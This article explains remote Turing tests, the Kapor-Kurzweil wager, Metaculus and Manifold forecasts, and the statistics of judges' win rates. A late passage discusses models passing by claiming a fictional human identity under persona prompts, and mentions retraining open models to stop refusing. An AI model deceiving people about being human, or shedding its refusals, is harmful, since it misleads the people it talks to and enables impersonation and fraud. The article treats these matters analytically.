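# Remote Turing tests as a forecasting target: what they measure and what has been reported

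## What a remote Turing test is

In a remote Turing test, a person exchanges messages with partners they cannot see and tries to tell machine from human. This person is the judge ("interrogator" in many papers), and each hidden partner, human or machine, is a witness. The test is remote because the judge and witnesses communicate only through text or, in some versions, speech and files. There is no single fixed protocol, and tests differ in length, number of witnesses and many other ways.

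Turing tests go back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a guessing game. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

In what Turing called the imitation game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, questions them in writing, and at the end says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can add that she is the real woman, but the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

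Taken literally, that is a comparative standard. If men posing as women fooled the interrogator in four games out of ten, a machine would have to do so in about four out of ten as well. Jack Copeland, who introduced the paper in a 2004 edition of Turing's writings, reads the man-woman game as part of the scoring. Turing was not quite consistent about whom the machine has to imitate. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, and the version that most researchers now treat as standard drops the man-woman stage and has one human and one machine each try to pass for the human. Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of papers on the test, gives the usual modern criterion, which is that the machine passes if the judge does no better than random guessing over many games.

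Turing also believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast of where the technology would stand around the year 2000, not a pass mark for the test. A judge who is right 70% of the time does much better than chance, so a machine could fulfil the forecast and still fail the test by Shieber's criterion. The five-minute limit also comes from the forecast, although later experimenters have made it a convention.

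Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. According to the 2008 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, programs in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest run as a Turing test, were still nowhere near the standard he had envisaged when the century ended, and judges could expose them with fairly unsubtle questions.

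### What the link hides and what it lets through

Turing kept the judge and witnesses apart to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. The judge may not see or touch the witnesses, who type their answers so that their tones of voice don't give anything away. Turing argued that a machine should not be penalised for its looks, any more than a man should be for losing a race against an aeroplane. No engineer claimed to be able to make artificial skin that would pass for the real thing, and Turing saw little point in covering a thinking machine with it even if someone could. Witnesses may brag about their strength or charms, but the judge cannot demand a demonstration. Turing also thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and said that if telepathy was real, the witnesses would need a "telepathy-proof room".

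Typed text can still reveal a great deal about the witness. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. The judge asks for 34957 plus 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The right answer is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error at that point, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because "deadly accuracy" would unmask it. A judge can therefore identify a machine from a single typed number if its answers are too accurate or arrive too fast. Longer answers also show the witness's reasoning, spelling, slang, humour and knowledge of things that a person of a certain age and place would know.

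A machine must therefore hide some of its strengths as well as its weaknesses. Turing saw that this invites an objection, because a machine might do something that should be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it fails the test. He called the objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the game well. His reply leaves open how to judge a machine that plays it badly.

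### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. The witness's pass rate is the share of conversations in which judges call it human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which judges pick it as the human, and blind guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

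Turing described both forms. In the 1950 paper he compared the game "with the player B omitted" to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a 1952 BBC radio discussion with the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. Each jury would judge repeatedly, and would sometimes be dealing with a man instead of a machine.

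The three-party form is probably harder for a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons. The judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's, while a two-party judge has only an idea of how people write. The three-party judge also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine. A two-party judge who doesn't know how often the witness is a machine can drift into calling everyone human, or everyone a machine.

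Either form of the test needs a series of games to show whether judges do better than chance. Shieber points out that the judge in a three-party test would still reject one of the witnesses even if both were people.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966, showed that a simple program could give the impression of a mind long before any program could hold a decent five-minute conversation. It had no model of what users were talking about. Weizenbaum (1966) explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans for keywords and finds "you", with "me" further along. It drops everything before "you", changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds a stock phrase in front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It does the same whatever word comes between "you" and "me". Some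 keywords outrank others, so a complaint about "everybody" gets the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If the program finds no keyword, it uses a remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose deliberately. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and supplied the knowledge and insight themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human, and he called this "a striking form of Turing's test".

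Conversations with ELIZA were a lenient form of Turing's test. Weizenbaum had found that the program did best when people were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so they weren't trying to expose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction: in Turing's game, the machine has to withstand questions from someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. Still, the tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities, called the ELIZA effect, is a standing worry about any test that relies on human judges. Experimenters have used ELIZA as a control, because if judges cannot identify it as the machine, their failure to identify a better one means very little.

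### One game from sign-up to verdict

Jones and Bergen, for example, ran five-minute games with psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who took part for course credit, and with paid workers from Prolific, an online service that finds research participants. A participant logged in and waited in a virtual lobby until another arrived. The software randomly made one of them the judge and the other the human witness, and picked a machine to be the second witness.

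The machine is usually a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to reply to whatever comes before. Without instructions it would fail by admitting that it is an AI system, so the experimenters give it a prompt. Their minimal prompt states that the model is about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal is to convince the interrogator that it is human. Their persona prompt adds a character and style for the model to adopt, those of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts also contain the instructions that the human participants received, a description of the interface, news from after the model's training, and local facts such as the rate of pay or the current psychology courses.

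The judge sees a screen resembling an ordinary messaging app, with two conversations side by side, and writes first to each witness. Everyone sends one message at a time, of at most 300 characters. Neither witness can see the other's conversation. The software briefly delays each of the machine's replies, with longer delays for longer messages.

The conversation ends after five minutes, or sooner if the judge is ready. The judge picks the witness they think is human, rates their confidence on a slider, and writes down their reasons. Nobody tells them whether they were right. Participants return to the lobby between rounds, and each plays eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness, before filling in a survey. The median game has eight messages and lasts 4.2 minutes, so most verdicts are based on little text.

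### What the designer has to decide

Turing specified few of these details. Jones and Bergen note that he did not say whether participants should be laypeople or experts, how much they should know about one another, or what should motivate them. They tried tests of five and fifteen minutes, and left expert judges, incentives and practice to later work. The directions below are therefore mostly reasonable expectations rather than measured effects. "Harder" means harder for the machine.

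- A longer test gives the judge more questions and the machine more chances to slip, so it should be harder.
- Expert judges, who know where language models tend to go wrong, should make the test harder than lay judges do.
- Money for correct verdicts should make it harder, since it gives the judge a reason to probe instead of chatting.
- Practice with feedback should also make it harder, because a judge who learns the truth after each game can drop the questions that don't work.
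- Human witnesses who share a campus or a trade with the judge make it harder, since they can refer to things an outsider would not know, while bored or terse ones make it easier.
- Delays before the machine's replies make it easier, because an instant paragraph would give the machine away.
- Each extra medium, such as speech or images, makes it harder by adding something else to imitate.
- Internet access cuts both ways: a judge who can look things up makes the test harder, and a machine that can look things up has an easier time with questions about this morning's news.

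Some of these choices interact. A judge who has an hour but doesn't know what to ask may do worse than a practised judge with five minutes, and a delay that hides a machine's speed in a text chat would sound odd on a telephone call. Two experiments called "Turing tests" can differ on every item in the list, so comparing their scores requires knowing how each was set up.

### Why people forecast it

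Turing's paper included a forecast with a date and a number, and others soon made their own. Shieber describes the history of AI research as "littered with predictions" that a machine was about to pass. The test appeals to forecasters partly because people who disagree about minds can still bet on the same event. Someone who is sure that a passing machine would not be intelligent may still expect one to pass by a certain year, so Shieber treats the question of whether a machine will pass as independent of whether it would be intelligent. The test also ends in either success or failure, which suits a bet, though Shieber considers it a drawback in a research goal because a failure does not show an engineer what to repair. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a standing bet on whether a machine will pass by 2029. Such bets are complicated by an argument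 that Shieber takes from the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who point out that judges learn, and that programs that would have convinced people a generation ago no longer do. A forecast about the test is therefore partly a forecast about the judges, and its terms have to specify who they will be.

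## The wager and the forecasting questions that use the test

In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*). Kapor predicted that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he is right and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong. The bet was the first on Long Bets, a site where the Long Now Foundation administers public wagers that can run for decades.

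### The terms

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor and left the finer details to a committee. Kurzweil (2002) describes the procedure in *A wager on the Turing test* as follows.

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or his designee has one seat and Kapor or his designee another. Those two choose a third member, and if they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a middle-ground position.
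2. The committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses, whom the rules call foils. The judges must not know the human witnesses, either personally or by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and the three human witnesses for two hours apiece, in text messages like those of a 2001 chat program. That is eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in all.
4. Each judge says of every witness whether it is human or machine. The computer passes this part if at least two of the three judges call it human.
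5. Each judge also ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes this part if its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two of the three human witnesses.
6. The computer must pass both parts.

Steps 3 to 6 make up one trial, and a session has at least three trials, so it includes at least 72 hours of interviews. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. If none does, for whatever reason, Kapor wins.

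The humans must be unenhanced by the standards of 2001, with no neural implants or help from an external machine intelligence, so a judge presumably may not ask a chatbot which questions to try. The computer can be any hardware and software that contains no biological neurons. All witnesses may invent their life stories. Kurzweil, the committee's members and the Foundation may call for early sessions. A committee member who calls for one has to find the money, and the Foundation can stop at two if more would be too much work. The rules provide for a final session in 2029.

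The wager's terms do not require the committee to choose expert judges. Kapor's argument relies on "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, so his representative will presumably want some experts.

### Why each man expects to win

Kapor thought the test hard because conversation can turn to any subject. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show Jeopardy, since both depend on retained facts. He doubted that a machine could connect ideas as people do, or talk convincingly about experiences that come from having a body, feelings and awareness. He argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit and has never been written down, so a machine that learns by reading will lack it. He also pointed to AI's record of failed promises, including the boom and bust in expert systems in the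 1980s, and expected the picture of the brain as a computer to become as outdated as earlier metaphors had.

Kurzweil argued from trends in hardware and brain research. He put the capacity of the human brain at about 20 million billion operations per second and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Improving scanners would show how each region works, and engineers would understand the principles well within thirty years. He thought this was manageable because the genome, by his count, contains only some 23 million bytes of useful information about the brain's initial design. The machine would then learn, partly by reading all of human literature. He agreed with Kapor that emotion was the hardest part, but he regarded it as another brain function that could be copied.

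Companies made language models fluent by training networks on enormous quantities of text rather than by copying a brain region by region, so a forecaster today can set aside most of the 2002 argument about scanners. Kapor expected a method close to this one to fail, but the models' fluency doesn't mean Kurzweil has won the bet, because Kapor's claim was about what a determined judge could draw out of a machine. Kapor's point about tacit knowledge is still useful as advice to the judges.

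Kurzweil would gain from an early pass, but he rejected a claimed one in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript, found the program lacking, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

### What the scoring rules demand

Let *p* be the chance that any one judge calls the computer human. The computer needs two or three such verdicts out of three. If the judges decide independently, its chance of passing the verdict part is

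3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 50%, the machine wins a majority of three verdicts exactly 50% of the time. A *p* of 30%, the rate of wrong identifications in Turing's forecast for the year 2000, gives 22%. A *p* of 73%, the win rate of one language model in a three-party experiment with five-minute games, gives about 82%. Taking the majority of three verdicts therefore raises the machine's chance of winning if *p* is above 50% and lowers it if *p* is below 50%.

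The 82% is not a forecast, partly because the judges are not really independent. All three talk to the same computer, with the same invented life story and the same blind spots, so a type of question that exposes it to one judge will probably expose it to the others. If the judges always agreed, the chance of passing would be *p*, or 73%. For a weaker machine, dependence between judges would raise the chance from 22% towards 30%.

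The bigger doubt is whether a result from a short test applies to the wager. A judge in a three-party test has to choose between two witnesses, while a judge in the wager gives a separate verdict on each witness and can call all four human. The wager's interviews are also 24 times as long. Suppose that a machine has a 5% risk of giving itself away in each five minutes of conversation. It has a 29% chance of getting through two hours with one judge (0.95^24) and about a 21% chance of satisfying the verdict rule. If the risk is 1%, those chances are 79% and 88%. These two machines would be hard to tell apart in five-minute games, where the judges' guessing would hide so small a difference, but the first would probably lose the bet for Kurzweil and the second would probably pass the verdict part.

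A computer can fail the ranking rule even if all three judges have called it human. If two judges rank it last, its median rank is 1, and every human witness has a median of at least 2. If the judges cannot distinguish the computer from the people, its place in their rankings is random. Counting the possible rankings shows that it then matches or beats two of the three human witnesses in 9 cases out of 16, or 56%. The figure is above one half only because ties count in the computer's favour.

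The computer's chances therefore depend heavily on how many of a session's three or more trials it has to pass, which the rules leave open. Assuming the verdict part never stops it, a perfect imitation would succeed 92% of the time if it had to pass at least one of three trials, 59% if it had to pass two, and 18% if it had to pass all three. The committee may settle the number when it writes the detailed procedures. Until then, anyone forecasting the wager also has to forecast what two opponents and a third person will decide.

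### Barnett's two questions

Metaculus is an online platform that combines the probabilities or dates its users enter into a community forecast. Barnett (2020) turned the wager into a Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* He later wrote *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022), which does not depend on the bet. Its resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling the question, define the terms in its title.

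- A test is long if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- It is informed if all the judges and all the human witnesses have an expert-level understanding of current AI and of the ways in which it fails.
- It is adversarial if the judges honestly try to unmask the AI and the human witnesses honestly try to show that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses.

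The test can use any medium that allows natural language. Metaculus resolves the question to the date of the first credible document that describes a pass. Its administrators decide whether the test was well designed and free of cheating.

This test is much harder than the wager in one respect, because every human taking part knows how AI systems fail. The witnesses know what to do that a machine can't, and the judges know what to look for. But the pass mark is low. Barnett's example has five human witnesses, and the AI passes if at least half the judges wrongly name one of them as the impostor. The AI need only beat one of the five, whereas in the wager it has to match two human witnesses out of three. Judges guessing at random would identify the AI one time in six, so they could do three times better than chance, identifying it half the time, and it would still pass. It would fail by Shieber's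 criterion, which requires judges to do no better than guessing.

The two-hour condition also has a loophole. Its literal wording allows a session in which the AI spends two hours with judges in total, perhaps twenty minutes with each of six, whereas the wager requires two hours with each judge. An administrator might well reject the shorter version as badly designed, but would not be required to.

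### Weakly general AI and the Loebner Prize

Two Metaculus questions with far more forecasters than Barnett's make a Turing test one condition among several. A user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
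- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

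A single unified system has to do all of this. Four specialised programs would not count.

The first condition refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest sponsored by the businessman Hugh Loebner that ran from 1991 to 2019. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze medal, however unconvincing it was. Loebner reserved a silver medal for a program that judges could not distinguish from a person in text, and a gold medal for one that could manage the same with sound and pictures. No program ever won either. Shieber criticized the prize's design. The annual bronze medal broke two of the principles for such prizes that the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* attributes to him, which are to give an award only when somebody has earned it and to judge entrants by an absolute standard instead of against one another.

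A forecasting question can fail along with the institution it relies on. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021, and the site closed it on 27 October with the result "Ambiguous". Only five people had made a forecast, with a median of July 2031. The question on weakly general AI is better protected, because a test "of the type" that would win the medal is enough. Metaculus administrators have said that they take this to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, citing the Winograd questions that Loebner judges used to put to the chatbots. That reading is stricter than the prize's history requires, and a five-minute test with untrained judges might satisfy a looser one.

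### The first general AI system

The companion question, on the first general AI system, has stricter requirements. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its text. The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can exchange text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. Metaculus calls the test adversarial, meaning that the judges are told to unmask the computer and to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants.

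The same system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from human-readable instructions when given suitable robotic hardware. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many academic fields, and solve a high share of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Each task must be one that some humans can complete, though typical graduates no longer need to be able to. The Decoder adds that the system must be able to explain its actions, which is part of what Metaculus means by "unified".

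The Turing condition is detailed, but it doesn't specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the AI has to convince. It requires a system that can "reliably" pass, yet a single demonstration is enough if the administrators think the test is well designed. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether an AI that convinced four out of ten judges had met the condition.

### The forecasts

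The newest figures found come from different months, so the dates in the table matter. Manifold is a prediction market where people use play money to trade shares in outcomes. A share's price serves as the outcome's probability.

| Event | Forecast | Participants | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer passes the wager's test before 2030 | 85% | 525 | October 2025 | Barnett |
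| The same | 54% | 985 | June 2026 | Manifold |
| A long, informed, adversarial test is passed | median May 2029 | 175 | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| First weakly general AI | median September 2027 | about 1,800 | October 2026 | Metaculus |
| First general AI system | median November 2030 | about 1,900 | October 2026 | Metaculus |

Forecasters' predictions varied considerably around the medians. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to October 2033 for the long, informed, adversarial test, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the first general AI system.

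The forecasts also move a lot. In July 2026 the two general-AI medians on Metaculus were August 2028 and October 2032, so within three months the first had moved earlier by about eleven months and the second by about two years. In October 2025, Anthony's question had a median of 17 October 2027 and its companion had a median of June 2033. The companion's largest recorded swing came before that, when its median dropped from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder. The forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test has been steadier and has moved later, from December 2028 in February 2025, when the Metaculus question had 171 forecasters, to May 2029 in October 2025.

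In October 2025, Metaculus users gave the wager's test an 85% chance of a pass before 2030, but put even odds on the long, informed, adversarial test by May 2029 and reached 75% only in October 2033. This implies a chance of between 50% and 75% for the second test by the end of 2029. Expert judges may account for the difference. The wager also has a foundation that plans to hold a session in 2029, while the other test needs a volunteer. But the wager has the harder pass mark, and a perfect imitation could fail it. The 85% looks high for that reason alone, unless forecasters expect several sessions or a generous committee. Neither figure is much of a guide to what an AI could do outside a conversation. A separate question, on whether one will turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform by the same deadline, stood at 13%.

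The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest for superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and specialists, included similar questions. One was about the date of "Advanced AI". Another was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which depends only on his opinion and requires no test. By the end of October 2022, the superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm this by 2030. The Metaculus medians at that time were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the stronger version. Some of that gap comes from the definitions and some from who was forecasting, since superforecasters in the tournament generally gave AI developments lower odds than the specialists did.

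### Metaculus against Manifold

Manifold and Metaculus have differed by about 30 percentage points on the wager. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was at 60% in July 2025. In November 2025, two related questions on the wager, listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*, were at 52% and 55%. The Metaculus forecast had been 85% a few weeks earlier.

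Differences in wording could explain some of this. The July market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, and no other Turing test counts. Traders there have to allow for the chance that a capable machine exists and the Foundation announces nothing. But wording can't explain all of it, because the Manifold question at 55% has the same title as Barnett's question on Metaculus. Differences in the crowds and their incentives more likely explain the rest. A trader who buys at 55% and expects to be right still has to tie up play money until 2030 and forgo quicker profits elsewhere, so the price may stay too close to 50%. A Metaculus user can leave an old forecast of 90% in place without giving anything up. Neither forecast should be treated as precise to within ten points.

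Manifold's best-known market on the subject, *AGI When?*, pays out according to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. It lists the wager and Barnett's Metaculus question as suitable standards. The headline figure Manifold displayed was 2031 in April 2025 and 2032 in December, but it had jumped to 2046 by 9 May 2026.

We can probably learn little about AI from the jump. The headline figure is a mean over the years on offer, so bets on the last years can move it a lot. When it stood at 2031, one trader noticed that the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median no later than 2029. The 2046 figure also conflicts with Manifold's own probability for the wager, although the two were recorded only a month apart. If there is a 54% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, and the market counts every later outcome as 2050 at the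 latest, the mean cannot exceed 0.54 × 2029 + 0.46 × 2050, or about 2039. It is worth checking the probabilities for single years before quoting the headline figure as the crowd's date for AGI.

### From the Silver test to AGI

If a pass were a sign that AGI was close, forecasters should expect a short delay between the two. Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) is about that delay. In November 2025 the median forecast was 1.3 years, and the middle half of the forecast ran from roughly one year to two and a half, with only 41 people contributing.

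The 1.3-year figure is hard to reconcile with the two questions that drew far more forecasters. A weakly general AI must by definition be able to pass a Silver-type test, so the first pass cannot come later than the first weakly general AI. If "AGI" means much the same in each question, the delay from a Silver pass to AGI should be at least as long as the delay from weakly general AI to the first general AI system. In October 2025 the medians for those two events were more than five and a half years apart. The median of a delay need not equal the difference between two medians, which can explain part of the mismatch. The small number of forecasters behind the 1.3 years, and the age of their forecasts, could explain the rest. The figure is therefore weak evidence that AGI would quickly follow a pass, and the forecasts on the other two questions implied a longer wait.

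### How a question can fail to measure the machine

All these forecasts depend both on what a machine can do and on whether someone produces a document, a medal or an announcement to prove it. The simplest reason a capable machine might go unproven is that nobody stages the test. When traders on Manifold asked when the real tests would take place, the replies were that none seemed to be planned, except that Long Bets appeared committed to one in 2029. A university department could pay for a session of three trials, which needs 72 hours of judging and 54 hours from human witnesses. But somebody must have a reason to organise it, and there must be a machine whose makers have prepared it to pretend to be human.

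If nobody runs the test, the effect differs by question. Kapor wins the wager by default. Barnett's date question has no default, so the forecast moves later, and a later median may reflect either slower expected progress in AI or a longer expected wait for someone to run the test. The headline market on Manifold is supposed to depend on whether an AI is capable of passing, so its managers can resolve it without a test, but they would have to guess the result. Traders have also suggested that one of the two bettors might concede before 2029, which would presumably decide who pays, but on grounds the bettors chose themselves.

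Bundling conditions causes a different problem, because the first weakly general AI arrives only when the last of four conditions is met, and readers cannot tell from the forecast which condition that will be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it will be the Turing test, the only condition with opponents who adapt to the machine. A judge can change the subject as soon as a line of questioning stops working, whereas a mathematics exam has a fixed syllabus that a chatbot can practise for. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" for other reasons, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement of a unified system.

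Combining several conditions in one question also makes the forecast harder to interpret. If each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by some date, and they are independent, the chance that all four are met is only 41%. If they are positively correlated, it can be as high as 80%. A reader who sees 41% for the combined question cannot tell whether the forecasters think passing the Turing test is likely or unlikely. In the question about the first general AI system, the delay could come from a robot's failure to fit the wheels on a model Ferrari, which has nothing to do with conversation. Barnett's single-test question is more informative about the Turing test, even though it has a tenth as many forecasters.

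A language model capable of passing the test could still fail because companies train commercial models to refuse certain requests. A judge who knows this could ask for an obscene joke or advice on breaking into a shed. One person might comply, another might swear, and a third might ask what is wrong with the judge, whereas a commercial model tends to decline politely. One refusal is weak evidence, since people refuse things too, but a judge could make a dozen such requests in two hours, and a consistent pattern of refusals would distinguish the machine from the three human witnesses.

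Kurzweil described a milder version of this in 2002, when he wrote that the machine would need a fictional human history because it could not pass if it was honest about its origins. One trader on Manifold argued, probably too strongly, that nobody will ever train an AI to lie to the extent the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms. A persona prompt already gets models to claim to be human for five minutes, and anyone with the skill and the computers can retrain an openly published model to stop refusing. But the best models are usually not openly published, so entering the strongest candidate in the 2029 session may require its maker's cooperation. A company worried about fraud and impersonation has good reasons to refuse, and a forecast for the wager has to account for that possibility.

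## What a win rate measures

The pass rate of a two-party test and the win rate of a three-party test are both simple proportions, but only the win rate determines the judges' accuracy. A three-party judge has to pick one of two witnesses as the human, so the judges' accuracy is 100% minus the machine's win rate. If a machine wins 45% of its games, its judges were right 55% of the time. A two-party judge gives a separate verdict on each witness, so humans and machines can both have pass rates of 80%, or both 20%.

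### How a small study lets a machine pass

In 1976 the philosopher James Moor proposed asking whether a judge's chance of identifying the machine is "significantly greater than 50 percent" (quoted in Kabbach 2025, *Normality and the Turing Test*). Under this rule a machine passes unless the experimenters find evidence against it. The null hypothesis is that judges are only guessing, and by convention researchers reject it if guessing would produce so lopsided a result less than 5% of the time. If they can't reject it, either the judges cannot tell or the experiment was too weak to detect that they can. Hayes and Ford made this objection in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), where they said that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, and that Turing's game is such a design.

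In the three-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, for example, LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games, or 45%, when undergraduates were the judges. If the judges had been guessing, it would have won 54 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(108 × 0.25), or about 5.2. Its 49 wins are about one standard deviation below that average, and guessing would produce a shortfall at least that large about 17% of the time. The published *P* value is 0.08, which doesn't match the published test statistic of −0.961. But both 8% and 17% are above the 5% threshold, so the model passed with these judges.

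To fail, its win rate would have had to be below

0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.25 ÷ 108) ≈ 42%.

Suppose judges can tell the model from a human slightly better than chance, so that the model's true win rate, the one it would approach over thousands of games, is 45%. In a study of 108 games, its observed rate would fall below 42% only about 27% of the time. The experimenters would catch the machine in those cases and pass it in the rest. The 49 wins are compatible with any true rate from about 36% to 55%.

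Models can pass smaller studies even more easily. In the same experiment, GPT-4.5 without a persona prompt won 32 of 76 games with judges from Prolific (42%), which was not significantly below 50%. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish study of 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, and the model met the preregistered criterion for passing. But with 33 decided verdicts, judges would have needed 22 correct answers to show that they were better than chance. Judges who are really right 60% of the time would manage that in only about a quarter of such studies, so fairly competent judges could easily produce the same nearly even split as judges who were guessing.

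### Showing that a machine is close to 50%

The remedy is to make the experimenters prove the similarity. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends choosing in advance the largest difference that still counts as "the same", then checking whether the results rule out anything larger. In a Turing test with a margin of five percentage points, for example, the experimenters would have to show that the true win rate is above 45%. The guide calls a one-sided claim like this non-inferiority and reserves "equivalence" for claims that limit the difference in both directions. The usual equivalence test, as described in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin.

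This takes many more games. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number that gives an 80% chance of showing that it is above 45% is

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 620.

The 1.645 gives at most a 5% risk of wrongly passing a machine whose true rate is 45%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of success. With 108 games, that chance is about 27%. Showing that the rate is also below 55% takes about 860 games.

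Halving the margin quadruples the number of games needed. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which is about replacing human annotators with language models, bases the margin on how much human annotators disagree with one another. Turing testers could do something similar by running games with two human witnesses and measuring how far individual people's win rates stray from 50%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that its results support instead of choosing one. For LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 games, that margin would be 12.5 points below 50%. In a later test with fifteen-minute games and Prolific judges, the same model won 84 of 151, and the margin would be about one point. Both results pass under the usual rule, but the later one is much better evidence that the judges had no advantage.

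All these calculations treat the games as independent, but games that share a participant usually aren't. If each person judges *m* games against the same machine, and the correlation between one person's verdicts is *r*, the required number of games grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four games each and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 620 to about 810.

Jones and Bergen avoided the worst of this, because none of their judges met the same persona-prompted model twice in the five-minute games. But each participant was also a witness in four games, so one unconvincing person could give the same machine more than one easy win. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a judge who has spotted one AI may also look for the same behaviour in the next game and be misled by a different model. Experimenters can account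 for shared participants by resampling people instead of games in the analysis, or they can let everyone play only once.

### Why ELIZA takes part

Judges who click at random give every machine a win rate of about 50%, so a machine can pass a careless experiment no matter how many games are played. Jones and Bergen controlled for this by including ELIZA, which won 11 of 60 games with the undergraduates and 20 of 73 with the Prolific judges. Both rates are well below 50%, so the judges can't all have been guessing at random.

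The check also gives a rough idea of how much inattention could affect win rates. Suppose that every attentive undergraduate identified ELIZA as the machine, and that it won only when judges guessed at random. Its 18% win rate would then mean that 37% of the verdicts were random. Without those verdicts, LLaMa's win rate of 45% would be about 43%. Even this small correction is probably too large, since some attentive judges may have had reasons for choosing ELIZA. Random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%, so they can't explain a rate far above that.

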